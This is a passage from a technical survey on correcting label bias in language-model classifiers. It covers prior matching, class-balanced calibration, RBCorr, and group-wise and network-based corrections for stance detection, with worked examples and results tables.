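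No formula gives the solution directly, but Estienne and colleagues reach it in steps. With two labels, each step multiplies the current estimate of the bias by the odds of the average corrected probability and divides the result by the odds of the label's share in the sample. In the example, the estimates start from no bias, go through 2.08, 2.63, 2.86 and 2.95, and approach 3. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities gives the first value, 2.08. On four datasets with GPT-2 XL, stopping after the first step gave about the same error rate as continuing until the estimate settled, which in turn gave the same results as an ordinary logistic regression program with the slope fixed at 1.

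The estimate depends only on the counts, so shuffling the labels at random among the reviews would leave it at 3 to 1, even if many glowing reviews ended up labelled "Negative". A successful fit is therefore no evidence that the product model holds, or that the language model can tell good reviews from bad ones.

For the same reason, annotators' mistakes don't change the estimate if they cancel out. If annotators mislabel equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the estimate stays at 3 to 1. If they mislabel one in ten negative reviews and no positive ones, the share of positive labels rises to 55%, and the estimate falls to 2.2 to 1.

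### Matching class shares without labels

Anyone who knows the class shares can use them in place of $n_y/n$ and needs no labels. Liusie and colleagues call this prior matching. They search for the factors that make the corrected probabilities of unlabelled inputs average to the class shares, or to an even split if the shares are unknown.

Prior matching avoids the errors of the simpler averages in the previous section. In the example where a third of the reviews were positive with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.3, both averages gave the wrong value for the bias, which was 3 to 1. Prior matching gives the right value, because dividing the odds by 3 restores the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.5 over the reviews.

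Liusie and colleagues tested the method on FlanT5 large, an instruction-tuned model. They combined six prompts per task with 25 pairs of label words, or 64 triples for three-class tasks. They assumed an even split and compared the results with those from the best factors they could find using the correct labels. The table gives the average accuracy over all prompts and label words.

| Task | Uncorrected | Empty input | Prior matching | Tuned on labels |
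|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 78.8% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 86.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| SNLI (does one text follow from another?) | 45.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| MNLI (same question, more varied texts) | 43.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 65.4% | 77.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

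On five of the six tasks, prior matching came within 1 point of the factors tuned on labels. On QQP it fell 3.2 points short. QQP is the task where an even split is the wrong assumption, because roughly two thirds of its pairs belong to one class.

The gap on QQP was wider for a smaller model, FlanT5 base, which scored 58.5% with prior matching and 65.3% with the tuned factors. Always giving the more common answer would score about as high as the tuned factors, so with a model this weak, tuning on labels may have improved accuracy mainly by shifting nearly all predictions to that answer.

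Liusie and colleagues chose the tuned factors to maximise accuracy, so the factors are not maximum-likelihood estimates. Accuracy depends on which input has which label, not only on how many inputs have each label, but it is a poor guide to the size of the bias. In the example of warm and cool reviews, with any estimate between 0.75 to 1 and 12 to 1, the corrected model labels the warm reviews positive and the cool ones negative, and is right 80% of the time. The true value of 3 therefore gives the same accuracy as 1 or 10, although the three values give very different probabilities.

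Dang and Ngo compared estimates with and without labels more directly. They fitted one set of constants by maximum likelihood on correct answers and obtained another by subtracting each option letter's mean log-probability, which needs no labels. They made both estimates for all benchmarks together and for each benchmark separately, using one half of the questions for estimation and the other for testing. The table shows the change in average accuracy over 36 benchmarks, in percentage points.

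| Model | All benchmarks, no labels | All benchmarks, labels | Each benchmark, no labels | Each benchmark, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.7 | +0.1 | +4.4 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +1.8 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.6 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

The labels made a difference of at most 0.6 points in either direction, far less than the uncertainty of the gains. For example, the 95% interval around the gain of 5.0 runs from 2.8 to 7.0.

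Yan and colleagues also needed no labels to correct a model that had collapsed onto "unknown". They fitted the two constants on the model's scores for 1,000 problems. This raised macro-F1 on their synthetic problems from chance to 0.602 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 0.570 for the 4-billion-parameter one. On ANLI, a set of text pairs that people wrote to mislead models, the smaller model improved from 0.478 to 0.571.

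### Class shares from small samples

If the class shares are unknown, one can estimate them by counting labels, but the counts are unreliable in a small sample. Estienne and colleagues compared using counted shares with assuming an even split on GPT-2 XL. Both methods reduced the error rate on three of the four datasets with as few as 10 samples.

The exception was DBPedia, which has 14 topics. With fewer than 80 samples, correcting with counted shares made the classifier worse than leaving it uncorrected. A random sample of 40 documents is missing at least one of the 14 topics more than half the time, and the fitted correction then rules that topic out. Assuming an even split worked better because DBPedia's topics are nearly equally common.

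On TREC, by contrast, where the six question types range from 2% to 28% of the data, the counted shares gave a lower error rate than an even split when there were enough samples. With 40 samples, the counted shares did worse than an even split on most of the datasets. Estienne and colleagues suggest that people would usually take the shares from what they know about the task, which avoids the problem if that knowledge is accurate.

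### When the classes are unequal

Suppose now that warm reviews are three times as common as cool ones, while the bias is still 3 to 1. The true share of positive reviews is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The methods now disagree:

| Method | Estimated bias | Warm, corrected | Cool, corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an even split | 6.9 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean log-odds of all reviews | 6 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
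| Mean log-odds of a class-balanced sample | 4.9 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Matching the true share of 65% | 3 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The mean log-odds is 0.75 × 2.48 − 0.25 × 0.29 = 1.79, which corresponds to a bias of 6 to 1. The actual bias is 3 to 1. The estimate is twice that because most of the reviews are favourable, and the method includes this imbalance in the bias. Matching an even split produces the same error.

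A class-balanced sample has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so drawing one requires labels. Balancing the classes removes part of the error. Warm reviews are so common that 43% of the negative reviews are warm, along with 92% of the positive ones. A balanced sample is therefore still 68% warm, and its mean log-odds gives an estimated bias of 4.9 to 1.

To see when balancing is enough, let $m_+$ be the mean unbiased log-odds of the positive reviews and $m_-$ that of the negative ones. The estimate from a class-balanced sample is

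$$\log\frac{b(\text{Positive})}{b(\text{Negative})} + \frac{m_+ + m_-}{2}$$

The estimate is exact if $m_+ = -m_-$, meaning that positive reviews lie as far above even odds on average as negative reviews lie below them. With equally many warm and cool reviews, the two means are 0.83 and −0.83, so the estimate is exact. With three times as many warm ones, the means are 1.17 and −0.20, and the estimate is off by half their sum, 0.49. Equal class sizes alone do not guarantee the symmetry, as the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 shows.

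Matching an even split on the class-balanced sample, instead of averaging its log-odds, gives an estimate of 5.6 to 1. This is the true bias multiplied by 65/35, the odds of a positive review in the full data. Dividing by this estimate gives the right probabilities for a population in which the classes are equally common. Multiplying the corrected odds by 65/35 then gives the right probabilities for the actual reviews. This two-step correction can be worthwhile when one class is so rare that a random sample would contain very few examples of it.

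### How many samples the estimate needs

The precision of the maximum-likelihood estimate depends on how uncertain the labels are. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of $n$ times the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the unbiased probability of "Positive". For both warm and cool reviews, $p(1-p)$ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of the log-bias is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.16\, n}} = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

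With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.25. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.49, on each side of log 3. Exponentiating the endpoints gives a range from 1.8 to 4.9, which is 3 divided and multiplied by 1.63. The table gives approximate intervals for three ways of estimating the bias when warm and cool reviews are equally common.

| Samples | Random labelled sample | Unlabelled sample, known share of 50% | Mean log-odds, class-balanced sample |
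|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 to 9.0 | 1.3 to 6.8 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 4.9 | 2.1 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 to 3.5 | 2.7 to 3.4 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

Twenty labels are barely enough to rule out zero bias. The number of positive labels in a random sample varies by chance, and this variation shifts the fitted bias. Knowing the true share of positive reviews removes that source of error, so the same number of unlabelled reviews gives a narrower interval. The mean log-odds of a class-balanced sample is even more precise, needing about a fifth as many samples as the fit in the first column. But the last two columns depend on further assumptions. If the assumed share is wrong or the log-odds are not symmetric, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the sample grows.

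The number of labels needed also depends on the task. If the unbiased probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the average of $p(1-p)$ would be about 0.01 and the standard error would be four times as large. Even 100 labels would then leave an interval for the bias from about 0.4 to 22. This uncertainty would rarely change a decision, because few inputs would be close enough to the boundary.

### Averaging over a class-balanced sample in practice

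Bhatt and Ivanova's RBCorr, from February 2026, estimates the bias from a class-balanced sample. It averages each answer's log-probability over the sample and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on every other question. It uses the labels only to select the sample. The subtraction is the same as in batch calibration.

The twelve models came from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. The ten datasets were four sets of yes-or-no questions, two on whether one sentence follows from another, and the four subject groups of MMLU. Bhatt and Ivanova tried calibration sets of 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size. Accuracy rose only slightly beyond 100 questions, so they used 100 for their main results.

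They compared three corrections on the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the six datasets with two or three possible answers and the four with lettered options.

| Questions | Model version | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three answers | Base | +9.6 | +11.0 | +11.9 |
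| Two or three answers | Instruction-tuned | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Four options | Base | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Four options | Instruction-tuned | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The largest gain was 28.9 points, on the reading questions of bAbI, where the base version's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version reached 86.6% without correction, so most of the apparent difference in ability between the two versions on these questions was bias. On the four-option questions, RBCorr changed accuracy by less than a point, while contextual calibration lowered the base version's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points.

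RBCorr's average advantage over batch calibration was less than one point. A small advantage is expected because the classes are equally common in all ten datasets, so a random batch is already roughly balanced. Part of the remaining difference may arise because batch calibration processes questions in sequence and corrects the first ones with a rough estimate. The comparison does not include datasets in which some classes are more common than others, where a class-balanced sample should help most.

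Removing the bias does not necessarily maximise accuracy. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 11.7 points but reduced its bias only from 0.333 to 0.304, on a scale from 0 to 1. RBCorr reduced the bias to 0.111 but raised accuracy by only 5.4 points. Both methods divide by one factor per label, so RBCorr's factors were not the best possible ones for accuracy.

Bhatt and Ivanova also compared RBCorr with the published results of PriDe for four Llama 2 models on MMLU. RBCorr removed more of the preference for certain letters on two of the models, and PriDe removed more on the other two. PriDe needs about 15% more model runs, and RBCorr needs labels to balance its sample, so the choice depends mainly on whether the extra runs or the labels are easier to obtain.

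### Tuning the strength of the correction

Zhou and colleagues use labels differently. They keep the average from batch calibration, $\bar{s}(y)$, and fit a single number $\gamma$ that controls how much of it to subtract:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) = s(y \mid x) - \gamma\, \bar{s}(y)$$

A strength of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and a strength of 1 is ordinary batch calibration. The method tries many values between −5 and 5 and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on the labelled samples. One demonstration used 128 labelled samples per task.

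With two labels, the strength can shift the boundary by any amount, provided the two labels' averages differ. In the example with three times as many warm reviews, the log-odds average 1.79 but the true log-bias is 1.10, so a strength of 0.61 would give the right correction. With three labels, the correct shift requires two numbers, so a single strength is enough only if the estimated bias has the right proportions.

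On PaLM 2-S, tuning the strength raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. The gains were concentrated in a few tasks:

| Task | Strength of 1 | Tuned strength |
|---|---|---|
| CB (three classes, one rare) | 75.0% | 83.9% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 70.3% | 72.3% |
| Average of the other ten tasks | 75.1% | 74.8% |

The three tasks that gained the most all have clearly unequal classes, which violates batch calibration's assumption of an even split. On the other ten, tuning lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points. The losses were largest on ANLI and RTE, at 1.1 to 1.8 points, probably because the best strength on a small labelled set depends partly on chance. This fits the other studies, where labels add little once the class shares are known. The gain on CB is also uncertain because it amounts to five answers in a test set of 56.

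Estienne and colleagues found larger benefits from labels when they also let the slope vary, which goes beyond the product model.

### Using one estimate in another setting

A bias term that carried over to new tasks could be estimated once on a dataset with plenty of labels and then reused, but most of the transfers that Bhatt and Ivanova tried failed. They failed even though the models were from the same family and the datasets had the same type of question. Sampling error should have had little effect, since each calibration set had 500 questions. The table counts a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of each of the two benefits that the target's own estimate gave.

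| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points | −0.025 |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points | +0.030 |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points | +0.014 |

The average results, which do not depend on the strict 80% criterion, are also poor. An estimate borrowed from another dataset still helped slightly, but one borrowed from another model or prompt format did not improve accuracy and on average increased the bias. In the examples examined, transfer sometimes worked in one direction and failed in the other.

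Zheng and colleagues reported much better transfer for PriDe, which has the advantage of reordering the options, but they also tested it under easier conditions. Only the subject of the questions changed, while the model, the prompt format and the four lettered options stayed the same. They reported the average reduction in bias over 20 models, so a few failures would not stand out, whereas Bhatt and Ivanova counted each pair separately.

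Both studies found that the bias varies with the model and the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter Llama model was biased towards A and B on every benchmark, while GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to be biased towards C and B. Llama models of different sizes showed no common pattern, even though they had the same training data. Adding five solved examples to the prompt could reverse a bias. The 30-billion-parameter model was biased against C without examples and towards C with five.

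Dang and Ngo's results suggest that even a preference for certain answer letters does not always carry over between tasks. Their 36 benchmarks are more varied than the subjects of MMLU and include contracts, chess positions and phishing messages. For Qwen3.5-4B, a label-free correction shared by all benchmarks gained 0.7 points, while a separate correction for each gained 4.4. Each separate estimate came from about 30 questions at most, so sampling error probably made it less accurate. For the other two models, the difference between shared and separate corrections was less than a point.

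Reusing an estimate is therefore hard to justify when about 100 questions from the new task are enough for a fresh one. But even a fresh estimate may not suit every input. If chess positions and contracts need different corrections, two kinds of text within one dataset may too, and a single bias term fitted to both would be a compromise between them.

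## Estimating a bias that differs from input to input

Li and colleagues found that the bias in stance detection can differ between texts of the same dataset. Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a target, such as a person, policy or claim. Stance differs from sentiment, the emotional tone of a text. For example, "The policy is harsh but necessary", from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), has a negative tone but supports the policy.

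### Leans that depend on tone and target

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 on three datasets. SemEval-2016 consists of tweets about targets such as Hillary Clinton, atheism and climate change. P-Stance has tweets for or against Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. VAST covers thousands of topics.

Both models confused sentiment with stance, answering "favour" too often for positive texts and "against" too often for negative ones. One tweet called attacks on Trump "stupid" and "hollow". Its author supported Trump, but the model answered "against" and gave those words as its reason.

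The bias also depended on the target. Li and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation of recall across stances, as Zheng and colleagues do for option letters. For LLaMA-2, this spread was 6.8 points on tweets about abortion and 30.0 on tweets about climate change. The average spread over the targets measures target preference, and the average over positive, neutral and negative texts measures sentiment bias.

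These averages also include bias unrelated to sentiment or target. If a model recognised 90% of "against" texts and 60% of the others, whatever their tone, the sentiment measure would still be 14.1. On SemEval-2016, GPT-3.5's spreads were 29.4 for positive tweets, 25.2 for neutral ones and 26.8 for negative ones, so the average of 27.1 could come largely from a constant bias. The recalls themselves are better evidence of a sentiment effect, because they moved in opposite directions for positive and negative texts.

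Telling the models not to judge stance by emotion alone made little difference. For GPT-3.5, the sentiment measure fell from 27.1 to 23.8 on SemEval-2016 but rose from 28.7 to 30.5 on VAST. The results for prompting are mixed overall, although Li and colleagues conclude that it does not work. Adding four solved examples with written reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's sentiment measure on SemEval-2016 to 18.1 and raised its F1 score from 52.8 to 67.6. The same examples raised LLaMA-2's sentiment measure from 17.8 to 27.5.

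Newer evidence from a related task also suggests that prompting helps only partly. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models with definitions of toxic language, solved examples and automatically refined prompts. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them.

### One bias term per group

Li and colleagues start from the product model. In the notation used so far, with $x$ for the text, $t$ for the target and $C$ for the confounder, they write

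$$q(y \mid x, t) = p(y \mid x, t)\; b(y \mid C)$$

Li and colleagues replace the division by $b$ with a neural network that can treat every input differently. They reject dividing by a single $b$ estimated from the training samples as a whole because the bias differs between sentiments and targets.

There is a simpler option in between, which they skip. One can sort the inputs into groups and give each group $g$ its own bias term:

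$$p(y \mid x, t) \propto \frac{q(y \mid x, t)}{b_g(y)}$$

The maximum-likelihood fit works as before, except that it matches the label shares of each group instead of those of the whole sample.

With three labels, a bias term has two free ratios. Five targets and three sentiments make 15 groups, so the correction needs 30 numbers instead of 2. SemEval-2016 has 4,163 tweets about its five main targets, or about 280 per group on average, but the groups are very uneven. Only 26 of the 564 tweets about climate change are "against", and only about 6% of the tweets in the dataset have a neutral tone, so the group of neutral-toned climate tweets may contain only one or two that are "against". If it contains none, the fit rules out that label for the whole group.

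Adding up separate effects of target and sentiment requires fewer numbers:

$$\log b_g(y) = \alpha(y) + \beta_{\text{target}}(y) + \gamma_{\text{sentiment}}(y)$$

If one target and one sentiment serve as the baseline, this takes 2 × (1 + 4 + 2) = 14 numbers. But we must assume that a negative tone shifts the log-odds equally for every target, which may be wrong. An alarmed tweet about climate change usually comes from someone who wants action, whereas an angry tweet about a politician more often comes from an opponent.

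Grouping also requires knowing the group of each new input. Annotators had labelled the sentiment of the SemEval-2016 tweets, but Li and colleagues had to use GPT-4 to label sentiment in the other two datasets. A target that is missing from the calibration set has no bias term of its own, so most of VAST's topics cannot have separate terms.

### When the confounder also predicts the answer

Sentiment can mislead a model and still be real evidence of stance. The following shares come from the counts that Li and colleagues give for SemEval-2016:

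| Tone of the tweet | In favour | Against | Neutral stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31.8% | 44.2% | 24.0% |
| Neutral | 31.0% | 22.8% | 46.2% |
| Negative | 20.5% | 54.9% | 24.6% |

The odds of "against" over "in favour" are 2.7 to 1 for negative tweets and 1.4 to 1 for positive ones. A model should therefore answer "against" somewhat more often when the tone is negative. A tweet's target is even more informative about its stance than its tone is. In the same dataset, 59% of the tweets about climate change are in favour, compared with 17% of those about atheism.

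Suppose 70% of negative tweets are truly "against" and the rest "in favour", but the model gives "against" an average probability of 85%. A correction should lower that average to 70% and no further. The table shows three invented kinds of negative tweet that produce these averages if the model's bias is 3 to 1 towards "against".

| Kind of negative tweet | Share | True probability of "against" | Observed | Corrected to average 70% | Corrected to average 50% |
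|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Critical | 25% | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Irritated | 25% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | | | 70% | 75% | 70% |

Without a correction, the model labels every negative tweet "against" and is right 70% of the time. A correction that matches the true 70% share of "against" divides the odds of that label by 3, which restores the true probabilities and corrects the label of the irritated tweets. A correction that forces equal use of the two labels divides the odds by about 9. This changes the label of the critical tweets to "in favour", although most of them are "against", and the whole gain in accuracy disappears.

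The worse correction has the smaller spread of recalls here. After matching 70%, the model correctly labels 86% of the "against" tweets and 50% of the others, a spread of 17.9 points. After forcing equal use, the recalls are 64% and 83%, a spread of 9.5 points. A low value on Li and colleagues' measures therefore does not prove that a correction has removed only bias.

If positive tweets were the mirror image of these, a single bias term would not help. Half of all tweets would be "against", and the observed probabilities would also average 50%. The estimate would therefore show no bias, and accuracy would stay at 70%. Separate terms for each group would show biases of 3 to 1 in opposite directions.

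Labelled samples matter more here than for a single bias term, because people often know roughly how common each class is overall, but few would know what share of negative tweets about atheism are "against". Labelled samples can provide that share.

Estimating a separate bias for each input without labels can also remove real signal. Guo and Yuan tried this in the 45 cases where a model gave nearly every input the same label word. For each input, they subtracted the model's log-odds without solved examples from its log-odds with them. This restored accuracy in only 4 cases, while the ordinary "N/A" correction restored it in 16. This is probably because the model's answer without examples already contains evidence about the input, which the subtraction removes along with the bias.

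### A network in place of division

Li and colleagues call their method FACTUAL, for "counterfactual augmented calibration network". Given a prompt with four solved examples, the language model first outputs a stance and a written rationale. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, then takes the text, stance and rationale as input and outputs its own stance. Li and colleagues train RoBERTa on the true labels, so it learns when to keep the language model's answer and when to replace it.

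They also train it on rewritten texts, which GPT-3.5 produces in two ways:

- One version uses different words and emotions, and rewords the target, but keeps the stance. The label stays the same, so the network learns not to rely on tone or on the target's name.
- The other changes as little as possible to reverse the stance. The network learns which parts of a text determine the answer.

The training objective adds up three terms:

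$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reworded}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}$$

The terms for the original and reworded texts are ordinary cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the true label. The term for reversed texts has the opposite sign, so as written it lowers the probability of the original label but doesn't specify which other label is right.

Three researchers checked 500 rewritten samples and judged that 91% of the reworded texts and 89% of the reversed ones followed the instructions. Roughly one in ten training examples of each kind was therefore faulty.

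### Whether the network inverts a bias

Li and colleagues describe the network as approximating the inverse of the bias. Their equation omits the normaliser, a small defect that rescaling fixes.

A larger problem is that the network never receives the observed distribution. Li and colleagues say that their $P_{obs}$ stands for the stance the language model writes after choosing one label. As a distribution, this is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. Dividing 1, 0 and 0 by any three positive numbers and rescaling gives 1, 0 and 0 again, so no bias term, whether for all inputs or for one group, could change any answer. The network can change answers only because it also receives the text and the rationale.

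With that information, the network can learn the task itself. A supervised classifier that reads a tweet and predicts its stance does not have to represent the language model's bias. A bias that varies freely with the input can account for any difference between the language model's probabilities and any classifier's, so dividing the language model's probabilities by the network's and calling the result a bias does not show that the network has learned one.

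Neither the main results nor the appendices compare the network with plain division, whether by a single bias term or by one per group. Li and colleagues argue that estimating an overall bias, as PriDe does, is unsuitable for stance detection, but they do not test this claim. A test would require the label probabilities, which are available for an open model such as LLaMA-2.

### Accuracy with and without the rewritten texts

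The table gives F1 scores for the language model alone, for the network trained only on labelled texts, and for the full method. The score is averaged over "favour" and "against" on SemEval-2016 and P-Stance, and over "favour", "against" and "neutral" on VAST. For unseen targets, the network's training data contained no texts about the target being tested.

| Dataset and targets | Model | Uncorrected | Labels alone | Full method |
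|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016, known | GPT-3.5 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| SemEval-2016, known | LLaMA-2 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| SemEval-2016, unseen | GPT-3.5 | 71.5 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| SemEval-2016, unseen | LLaMA-2 | 65.1 | 59.8 | 69.6 |
| P-Stance, known | GPT-3.5 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| P-Stance, known | LLaMA-2 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| P-Stance, unseen | GPT-3.5 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| P-Stance, unseen | LLaMA-2 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
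| VAST, unseen | GPT-3.5 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| VAST, unseen | LLaMA-2 | 67.3 | 76.6 | 79.6 |

The full method improved on the language model in all ten rows, though sometimes by a point or less. Training on labels alone helped in five rows and hurt in the other five. Four of those five losses were on unseen targets, where supervised classifiers are usually weak. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 directly on the labels. It scored 72.7 on the known targets of SemEval-2016 but 52.8 on the unseen ones.

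The other loss, for GPT-3.5 on known targets, comes mostly from climate change, where F1 fell from 78.4 to 62.9. This is the target with only 26 "against" tweets. F1 also fell for abortion but rose for the other three targets.

VAST is the exception among the unseen targets, probably because its training set covers so many topics that the network learns something general about the task. RoBERTa trained on the texts alone scored 73.2 there, more than either uncorrected language model. It scored only 58.7 on the known targets of SemEval-2016, so the language model's answers and rationales contributed much more on that dataset. In both cases, the network seems to combine evidence from the text with evidence from the language model's output. Li and colleagues did not train the text-only RoBERTa on the rewritten texts, which would also be needed to measure how much the language model adds to the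 full method.

The reworded texts, which were designed to remove sentiment bias, improved F1 less than the reversed texts, which serve as examples of a change of stance. For GPT-3.5 on the known targets of SemEval-2016, leaving out the reversed texts lowered F1 by 4.5 points, while leaving out the reworded texts lowered it by 2.1. On VAST, leaving out the reworded texts lowered F1 by only 0.2 points with LLaMA-2 and 0.6 with GPT-3.5.

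The network also made the results depend less on the prompt. Across three prompts, GPT-3.5's own F1 on SemEval-2016 ranged from 65.4 to 73.3, while the full method's ranged from 73.6 to 76.2.

### Changes in measured bias

The next table shows the average spreads of recalls for sentiments and targets. Each cell lists the uncorrected model, the network trained on labels alone, and the full method. The targets are known for SemEval-2016 and P-Stance but unseen for VAST.

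| Dataset | Model | Sentiment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5 | 18.1, 12.9, 11.3 | 13.5, 11.8, 7.7 |
| SemEval-2016 | LLaMA-2 | 27.5, 15.4, 9.6 | 27.6, 12.1, 5.5 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 22.8, 18.0, 16.0 | 6.6, 4.4, 3.4 |
| P-Stance | LLaMA-2 | 22.8, 19.2, 17.2 | 11.6, 5.8, 2.8 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 | 16.3, 17.3, 13.3 | 18.4, 12.0, 7.0 |
| VAST | LLaMA-2 | 22.6, 21.9, 19.9 | 9.6, 11.4, 5.4 |

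The full method lowered every value, most clearly for LLaMA-2 on SemEval-2016. The value of 18.4 for GPT-3.5 on VAST is uncertain because Li and colleagues report 8.4 elsewhere in the paper. If 8.4 is right, the full method hardly changed that value.

Changes in bias did not always match changes in accuracy. On VAST, F1 rose by 10 to 12 points while the sentiment bias measure fell by only about 3, so most of the F1 gain must have come from something else. For GPT-3.5 on SemEval-2016, training on labels alone lowered both bias measures but also F1.

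Li and colleagues report that bias and F1 are negatively correlated across 97 combinations of model, method and data, at −0.40 for sentiment and −0.53 for targets. This does not show that removing bias raises accuracy, since a classifier that interprets the texts poorly will tend to have both more bias and a lower F1. The combinations also overlap, and the paper's component-by-component results for P-Stance are identical to its SemEval-2016 figures.

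### Later studies of stance bias

Balancing the data is one way to separate a confounder from the truth, because the confounder then no longer predicts the label. Sermsri and Panboonyuen (2025), in *Debiasing Large Language Models in Thai Political Stance Detection via Counterfactual Calibration*, collected 270 Thai tweets about three politicians, with every combination of stance and sentiment equally common. Sentiment therefore gives no information about stance in this data, so the correction should make the model use the labels equally often within each sentiment.

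Their version of FACTUAL creates new training texts by swapping one politician's name for another's. Compared with GPT-4 alone, it lowered the sentiment measure from 21.7 to 9.8 and raised F1 from 70.8 to 73.5. On politicians absent from the training data, the score rose from 56.4 to 65.2. The evidence is limited, because the 2.7-point gain in F1 on 270 tweets corresponds to only about seven answers, and there is again no comparison with plain division. A correction learned from balanced tweets could also reduce accuracy on ordinary tweets, where a negative tone does make opposition more likely.

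Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) used balanced samples to study dialect and writing complexity in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* Their main measure compares recall for one stance between groups of texts. A constant bias affects all groups and largely cancels out in this comparison, so the measure is a better test for a varying bias than the average spread within groups.

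Across five models, dialect had little effect, but complexity sometimes had a large one. Among posts that opposed marijuana, Mistral-7B correctly labelled the simply written ones up to 40 percentage points less often than the others. The direction of the effect could also differ between models. For posts about Barack Obama, three models tended to label complex writing as supportive, while Falcon-7B tended to label simple writing that way. Group-wise bias terms would therefore need separate estimates for each model and topic.

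A confounder can also come from the rest of the prompt. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, gave eight models background text about the target, from Wikipedia or a web search. The models' answers usually moved towards the stance and sentiment of the background, and most of these changes were errors. With background deliberately slanted using GPT-4o mini, F1 fell by up to 27.9 points. Only the background changed, so this is strong evidence that it caused these effects. Training two of the models on labelled tweets with the background included reduced the harm, but 25 of 48 trained versions still did worse than without the background.

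Current models do better on VAST without any training, although training on the labels still helps there. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 78.1 for GPT-5.6 and 74.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, reached 79.9 after training on the labels. It may mainly have learned the dataset's conventions, such as when a text counts as neutral. But on Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 and the trained Qwen model only 60.9. The study did not measure sentiment bias, so it does not show whether a text's tone still skews the newer models' stance predictions.

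### A bias that depends on the examples in the prompt

The bias can also differ between inputs because their prompts differ. Many systems choose new solved examples for each query, usually the ones most similar to it. Since the choice and order of examples affect the bias, each query then has its own bias. Estimating it with contentless inputs takes three extra model runs per query.

Surprise calibration avoids these runs. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, use probabilities that a language model already computes as it reads the prompt. Just before reaching each solved example's label, the model assigns that label a probability. The surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 0.11, and if it gave it 0.2, the surprise is 1.61.

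In tests on four two-class datasets, Tan and colleagues added one example at a time to a fixed prompt. The more surprising an added positive example was, the more the model's general preference shifted towards "positive". Surprising negative examples had the opposite effect.

The method records one number per label for each example. If $y_j$ is the correct label of example $j$ and $p_j(y)$ is the probability that the model gave to label $y$, the numbers are

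$$s_j(y) = \begin{cases} -\log p_j(y) & \text{if } y = y_j \\ \log p_j(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An example whose correct label "positive" had a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61 for "positive" and −0.22 for "negative". A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, turns the numbers for all the examples into one adjustment $a(y)$ per label. The corrected distribution is then

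$$p(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, e^{a(y)}$$

This is the product model with a bias term of $e^{-a(y)}$, which the network computes from the examples in each prompt.

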